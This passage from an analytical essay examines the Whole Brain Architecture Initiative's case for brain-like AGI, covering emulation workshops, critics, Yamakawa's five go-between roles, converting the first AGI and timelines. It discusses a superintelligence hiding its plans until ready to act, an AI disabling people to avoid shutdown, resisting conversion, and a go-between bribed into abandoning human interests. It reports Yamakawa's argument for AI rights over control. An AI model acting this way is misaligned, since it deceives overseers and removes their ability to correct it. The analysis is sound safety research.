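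He has also criticised researchers who present new kinds of AI as safer than language models. He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken, like environmentalists who oppose nuclear power, and that public worry about language models makes their work easier to promote. The Initiative's leaders offer a new kind of AI partly on grounds of safety, though he wasn't writing about the Initiative.

Mineault is more hopeful about studying the whole range of brain functions. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image-recognition system classify a photo of his chihuahua as a microwave. People are much harder to fool, and if researchers knew why, they could fix this security flaw, which larger models and datasets haven't removed. He also wants to know how people work out what someone meant by an ambiguous instruction. He argues that developers could copy such abilities one at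 a time without copying the whole brain. But copying them would make AI more capable as well as safer, so research on them doesn't pass Byrnes's test as easily as research on drives does.

### The emulation workshops

People interested in emulation have discussed these trade-offs at several meetings. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley 2019) summarises a Carboncopies meeting where the group's founder, Randal Koene, interviewed Sandberg, Goertzel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

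Thirty researchers met near Oxford in May 2023 to discuss whole brain emulation, when recent progress in AI was leading many people to expect AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports no consensus on the old concern that neuroscience for emulation might advance AGI without helping safety. Emulated people might help to oversee AI systems and solve alignment, but finding out how human thought works could speed up AI, and some neurotechnology might lead quickly to a non-human intelligence. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, told the meeting that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She thought emulation might be useful but stressed that its technical insights should stay confidential, whereas the Initiative's policy is to publish.

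According to the workshop report, the strategy depends on AGI not arriving very soon and on finding a way to speed up emulation significantly without creating other risks. The speakers disagreed about feasibility. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome thought an upload might be possible within five years, and that scanning a brain down to every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist, objected that other speakers had ignored glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, whose role in computation nobody can yet model.

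The next meeting, which brought 60 experts to Berkeley in May 2024, had a wider scope. Foresight Institute grouped the proposals into detailed emulation, cheaper approximations, brain-computer interfaces, and "prosocial" approaches that would build findings about empathy and social behaviour into AI. It described the prosocial approaches as cheaper and faster. They are the closest to what the Initiative hopes for, and they don't require an emulation. Foresight Institute's report, *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), includes a talk on brain mapping and AI safety by Andrew Payne, who co-wrote the proposal to map the brains of five mammals.

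These meetings show that informed people still see possible gains for alignment, but not how common that opinion is, because emulation workshop attendees tend to be interested in emulation. Some of them also want the transfer of ideas that Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen fear. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an emulation advocate values brain models as a way to study nature's solutions to computing problems "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

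### Whether brain research sets the pace

Bostrom and the 2011 workshop participants wrote before large language models, when it was quite plausible that AGI would require discoveries about the brain. The most capable AI systems have since come from training very large networks on text and other data. If AGI arrives this way, brain research will have done little to hasten it, and most of the extra risk in the argument disappears.

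Emulation research is also tiny compared with the AI industry. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI for mental work, and that the safety case for them is weak. This scepticism weakens both the hope that emulation will protect people and the fear of what the research produces along the way. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *I think you’re overly confident that WBE would be irrelevant* similarly distinguishes whether emulation before AGI would be good from whether it can happen, and considers its arrival before AGI very unlikely even with special funding.

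Benson-Tilsen could reply that his argument concerns research that succeeds, and that emulation has contributed little to AI because it hasn't got very far. He points to Flourish, a company with about $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has spoken of looking for the brain's "core algorithm". He could add that, with that much money available, AI companies would quickly use a real discovery, such as a published account of how the cortex learns.

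By the same reasoning, the Initiative would be dangerous if it succeeded. It has probably done very little to bring AGI closer, because it has a small budget, partial designs and no integrated system. But its founders were aiming for success when they presented the approach as a candidate for the fastest route to AGI, and the 2011 workshop's objection about time applies directly to that aim. When a reader asked whether the objection also counted against speeding up designed AI, the reply was that it did.

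### Two separate debates

None of these critics seems to have addressed the Initiative by name. Yudkowsky's paper, the 2011 workshop and Bostrom's book all came before it was founded. Eth defines brain-like AGI as a system that takes key features of the brain's architecture. That definition closely fits the Initiative's approach, but his argument is about such systems in general.

The Initiative doesn't appear to have answered them either. Yamakawa had cited Bostrom by August 2015, but his main statements don't discuss Bostrom's view that a brain-like AGI would be less safe than a designed one. Eth submitted his paper in August 2017, seven months after Yamakawa's lecture on affinity with human values, and there is no sign that either was responding to the other.

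Jilk, Herd and colleagues came closest to replying in 2017. They argued that nobody can fully verify any AGI. If they are right, Bostrom's hope of proofs gives designed systems less of an advantage than it seems to. They also proposed built-in social drives, which, if they worked, would remove his other reason for the low ranking.

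## Brain-like AGI as a go-between if other AI comes first

The Initiative's original safety argument was about the first AGI. In 2017 Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that an AGI made by the whole brain architecture approach could be humanity's first. If he was right, its human-like values would be in place before anyone built something stronger. Language models, which don't have a brain-like architecture, have since taken the lead. If one of them becomes the first AGI, a friendly brain-like system will arrive when other machines are already powerful.

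In 2024 Yamakawa offered a different reason for building brain-like AGI. In his essay on human-brain-like AI as a bridge, it helps people and superintelligences of other designs understand each other, and it doesn't have to come first. The essay doesn't mention language models, and he had expected since 2015 that AI might eventually move away from the brain's design, so language models may not be his only reason for the new argument. But unlike the old argument, the new one can still apply if language models reach AGI first.

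### The turn toward alignment research

By then the Initiative's leaders had become more involved in alignment research. In March 2023, just over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Japanese and Western researchers met for the two-day Japan AI Alignment Conference. *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023) lists a question session with Yudkowsky and a conversation about AI safety in the West and in Japan between Jaan Tallinn and Ryota Kanai, who runs the Japanese company Araya. Yamakawa gave a talk on the whole brain architecture approach, according to the University of Tokyo's publication list.

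Takahashi (2024) wrote in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* that the country had paid relatively little attention to long-term risks from AI. Takahashi was one of the Initiative's first vice-chairs and chairs the AI Alignment Network, which Kanai co-founded and where Yamakawa is a director. The network's projects at the time included interpreting transformers and studying whether humans, AI and superintelligence could reach a stable arrangement, neither of which needs a brain-like design.

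In a 2024 essay, Yamakawa argues that alignment research treats superintelligence as a tool, and that this approach will fail if people can't keep superintelligence under control. He thinks people should instead recognise superintelligences as holders of rights and build good relations with them as equals. He calls this "mutual alignment", because both sides would adjust while respecting each other's sovereignty and dignity. A brain-like AGI could help because it would think like a human at close to a superintelligence's speed, and researchers could interpret its computation by comparing it with the human nervous system.

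This is a considerable retreat from 2017, when the plan was to build an AGI that shared people's values. Now people would have to live alongside systems that might not share them. Yamakawa has since developed the wider idea in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), which calls for humans and diverse AIs to flourish together and protect each other's well-being. He also chairs the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which the AI Alignment Network launched in January 2026 to pursue this idea.

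### The five roles

Yamakawa gives five examples of what a brain-like AGI could do, with a sentence or two on each. Each role seems to need the conditions in the last column of this table, which are not his.

| Role | What the brain-like AGI would do | What the role depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Simulate human-like thought and behaviour so that other superintelligences can understand people | An accurate simulation, and superintelligences that want to understand |
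| Messenger | Explain to people how other superintelligences reason and what they have concluded among themselves | Honest disclosure, and reasoning that fits into human terms |
| Preserver | Carry on human ideas and culture, with human-like values and perhaps a virtual body | Values that last as the system changes |
| Successor | Survive and develop as humanity's descendant, with people's support | People's willingness to accept it as a descendant |
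| Advocate | Argue among superintelligences for the continued existence of living people, and promote their welfare | Concern for people, and an audience open to persuasion |

Suppose several superintelligences plan to cover a farming region with solar panels. The explainer would show them how the farmers are likely to react to losing their land. The messenger would tell the farmers what the superintelligences intend and why. The advocate would argue for building somewhere else. The preserver would keep the farmers' songs and customs alive whether or not the farmers stayed, and the successor would carry on with its own life.

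The explainer and the messenger mainly have to be accurate. The advocate also has to want people to do well, and a brain-like layout won't give it that motive unless developers add the right social drives.

A go-between that explains people accurately could also do harm. A superintelligence that can question a simulated person thousands of times can find out which lies the person would believe as easily as what would make them happy. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) suggests considering whether people should deceive a superintelligence into thinking humans have various kill switches, though it warns that such measures could destroy trust. That deception would be hard to keep secret if a go-between made human thinking easy to understand.

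### Why a stronger system might listen

The go-between would have no power of its own over a superintelligence, so it would need to bargain with something the superintelligence wanted or feared. A small country's ambassador similarly gets a hearing when the larger country wants or fears something.

Yamakawa has looked for things people could offer AIs. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used records of human games in its early training. A society of superintelligences might likewise consult human culture to work out its ethics, or use human labour. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, someone asked at a public event in July 2025 what humans could offer AIs, and Yamakawa suggested that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies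 have developed over a long time.

These benefits may not last. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat its predecessor, AlphaGo. A superintelligence could also learn from records of human culture and biology without living people. Yamakawa seems aware of the problem, because his paper proposes estimating when superintelligence would no longer need humans.

His proposal to recognise superintelligences' rights offers another possible reason to listen. A system that expects people to switch it off has a motive to disable them first. A credible promise not to switch it off would weaken that motive, and a go-between that both sides understood might make the promise easier to believe. But the promise has value only while people can still switch the system off. After that, they have little left to offer in return for good treatment.

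The go-between would be most useful to a superintelligence that already gave human interests some weight but was unsure what they were. An explainer could then prevent a serious mistake, and an advocate could point out interests the superintelligence had overlooked. An advocate might also find allies if there were many superintelligences with different aims, but would have little chance of persuading a single dominant system that didn't care about people at all.

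### Keeping up while remaining human-like

Yamakawa gives no evidence that a brain-like AGI could think at close to a superintelligence's speed. Byrnes's estimate that one might run a thousand times faster than a person makes the idea plausible if other systems are not much faster still. But speed alone would not be enough for a go-between, which must also understand what it is interpreting, just as a person interpreting at a physics conference needs to know some physics.

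Even a fast messenger would have to report to people who think at human speed. If superintelligences debated for one day at a thousand times that speed, a person would need 24,000 hours to hear it all. A report that took an hour to read would have to leave out nearly everything. People would depend on the messenger's judgement about what mattered and have no practical way to check what it had omitted.

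Some of a superintelligence's conclusions may not fit into human concepts. The computer scientist Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants according to the ants' concepts, with tasks such as building bridges and defending the colony, which prevents the humans from investigating the world scientifically. Even a perfect messenger would not help, because the ants have no concept of science to ask about. A go-between that thinks in human concepts may have trouble with the same ideas as the people it reports to.

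A weaker system can check some of a stronger one's work. Multiplying two numbers is much easier than factoring their product, and a go-between might similarly verify a proof it could never have found. A superintelligence's stated intentions are harder to verify, because it could lie about its plans and behave well until it was ready to act. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* itself calls for caution about whether a brain-like AGI could accurately convey a superintelligence's intentions.

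Developers could make the go-between more intelligent, but it might then become less human-like. A chain of go-betweens, each a little more advanced than the last, would keep the first one close to people, but the chain would also add errors. If each of five links passed on 90% of what mattered, only about 59% would reach the other end.

### Language models as explainers

Language models already do part of the explainer's job. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can describe what people want, fear and find offensive. A superintelligence developed from a language model would already have this knowledge and might not need to consult anyone. Language models can also put technical reasoning into plain words, which is much of the messenger's job.

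A brain-like AGI could offer something different from a language model if it reproduced the causes of human behaviour. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* quotes Max Schons, who led a recent report on brain emulation, as calling language models brain simulators "in a sense". Emulation, by contrast, means "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior in the first place". The distinction would matter most in situations nobody has written about. For example, a superintelligence might try to predict how people would feel after 300 years of life. A language model would have to extrapolate from novels and accounts of shorter lives, but an accurate model of human memory and motivation might make it possible to work out the answer.

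The Initiative's method aims for less than emulation, so a system built from a BRA might predict these reactions no better than a language model does. To show that the explainer was worth building, the Initiative would need to find cases where a brain-based model predicted people's behaviour and a language model didn't. Feelings that people seldom put into words would make good test cases.

### Converting the first AGI

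Yamakawa also wanted to prepare for someone else building the first AGI. He argued that it is important to be ready to convert the earliest AGI, whoever builds it, to a human-brain-like form. The Initiative would therefore create and publish its designs as early as possible, so they would be available when superintelligence appeared.

This plan gives BRAs a new purpose. The Initiative would not have to finish an AGI before its rivals if it had a specification that the winner could use. Workshops such as the one in February 2025 support the plan by collecting and sharing what the Initiative calls standardised design specifications. But open publication would no longer protect against monopoly as Yamakawa originally hoped, because if a company builds the first AGI from a language model, a free design for a brain-like one won't affect who owns the first AGI.

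He didn't explain how conversion would work. A language model's layers all perform much the same operations, and its knowledge of fear, memory and planning is mixed together in the same weights, so it has no amygdala for engineers to rewire. Engineers could instead build new modules from the BRAs and train them to imitate the old system. The new system would keep much of the old one's knowledge, but it might also keep the old one's goals. If the original had learned to flatter its users, modules trained to make the same choices would learn to flatter them too.

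Engineers could avoid this by giving the new system human-like drives and letting it learn from its own experience, but that would mean building another AGI, and the first would still exist. A smaller step would be to add brain-based parts to a language model. In 2023 several of the Initiative's researchers, including Yamakawa, proposed a roadmap for emotionally rich interaction with language models. It centred on how the amygdala produces fear and motivation, according to the University of Tokyo's publication list. Such a module might change how a language model responded to people, but most of the model's thinking would still happen in a network that no BRA describes.

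Engineers would also need to know whether a conversion had succeeded. *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a standard. Under its framework, developers can implement each uniform circuit either as a model of spiking neurons, which is closer to biology, or as a more abstract network, which takes less computation to run. They then test how closely the software resembles the brain, using much the same checks that Yamakawa listed in 2021, including simulated damage, but a converted AGI could pass all of these tests and still not care about people.

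Conversion might make the first AGI less safe. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that language models more or less follow common-sense instructions because most of their abilities come from imitating people. He doesn't expect the same technique to work for brain-like AGI, which would learn by reinforcement to pursue rewards. If he is right, converting a fairly obedient language model into brain-like AGI would mean giving up safety methods that partly work, when nobody has worked out how to make brain-like AGI safe.

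The owner of the first AGI would have little reason to agree to this, because conversion would take time and the result might be less capable than a competitor's unconverted system. At the July 2025 event, participants said that AI company employees find it hard to publicly endorse even the general idea of symbiosis, because their employers present AI as a tool.

The AGI might not agree to conversion either. Yamakawa's paper on post-singularity research assumes that a surviving superintelligence will want to preserve its own software, which conversion would replace. Engineers would have to convert it before it could stop them, and they would have very little time if AGI overtook humanity as quickly as Yamakawa expected.

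It would probably be more practical to leave the first AGI as it was and have it help build a brain-like one. This could be much faster than waiting for human engineers to build it. But people would then rely on an interpreter built with help from the AGI it interprets, so they would have to inspect it very carefully before trusting it.

### Whether a successor counts as safety

Neither the preserver role nor the successor role directly makes human extinction less likely, since brain-like AGI could fill either one perfectly after the last human had died. At most, these roles would make extinction a less complete loss. Someone who cares about human music and ideas might reasonably prefer a future with human-like machines to one with nothing human in it, but this is a different aim from keeping people alive.

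In his 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, Yamakawa discussed an older debate that divides along similar lines. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had predicted a war between people who believe humanity was born to create AI and should give way to it, and people who put human survival first. Yamakawa didn't find the premise very realistic, but he thought the possible damage was too great to ignore. On his own list, the advocate serves the goal of human survival, while the successor would satisfy those willing to give way to AI even if the advocate failed to save anyone.

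Combining these roles in one system also creates a conflict of interest. Suppose the other superintelligences offer the brain-like AGI a secure future if it stops arguing for human claims to land and energy. Humanity's advocate should refuse, but the AGI is also humanity's successor, which gives it a good reason to accept. It might persuade itself that accepting was best for humanity, since it would count itself as part of humanity's future. Developers could reduce the conflict by giving the roles to separate systems and making sure the advocate gained nothing from a settlement that left people out.

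### The time available

The Initiative's target of around 2030 was an average of estimates, so it was closer to a forecast than a schedule. Just over three years remain, and the Initiative has not completed the first milestone on its roadmap. In May 2025 Yamakawa and colleagues acknowledged that the approach was struggling to produce large-scale systems.

Other AI has meanwhile advanced quickly. By late 2026, agents based on language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Initiative's date for AGI may be about right even if its own approach contributes little to achieving it.

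Byrnes argued in January 2026 that language models were not AGI. His test was whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. He thought the models of the time fell far short because people still had to assign their tasks and keep larger projects on course. He also wrote that language models, unlike human societies, can't really work things out beyond what people already know. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against this second claim. It is weaker evidence against his claim that the models were not AGI, since running a company for years requires much more independence than finding a proof.

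If Byrnes is right, brain-like AGI could still come first, and Yamakawa's original argument would apply again, along with the objections to it. But Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, between 2031 and 2051, though he admits it could come earlier or later than that. Even 2031 is after the Initiative's date. His forecast also covers brain-like AGI from any developer, including those who ignore the Initiative's designs and give the AGI whatever rewards they like.

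If he is wrong, the go-between may arrive too late. If a language model became AGI in 2029 and a brain-like one took until 2035, people would have no go-between during the six years when relations with superintelligence were first forming, unless the first AGI helped to finish one sooner. Early publication could shorten that wait, and is the only part of the plan that the Initiative can carry out on its own. With the designs published so far, however, the first AGI would still have to work out most of the brain for itself.
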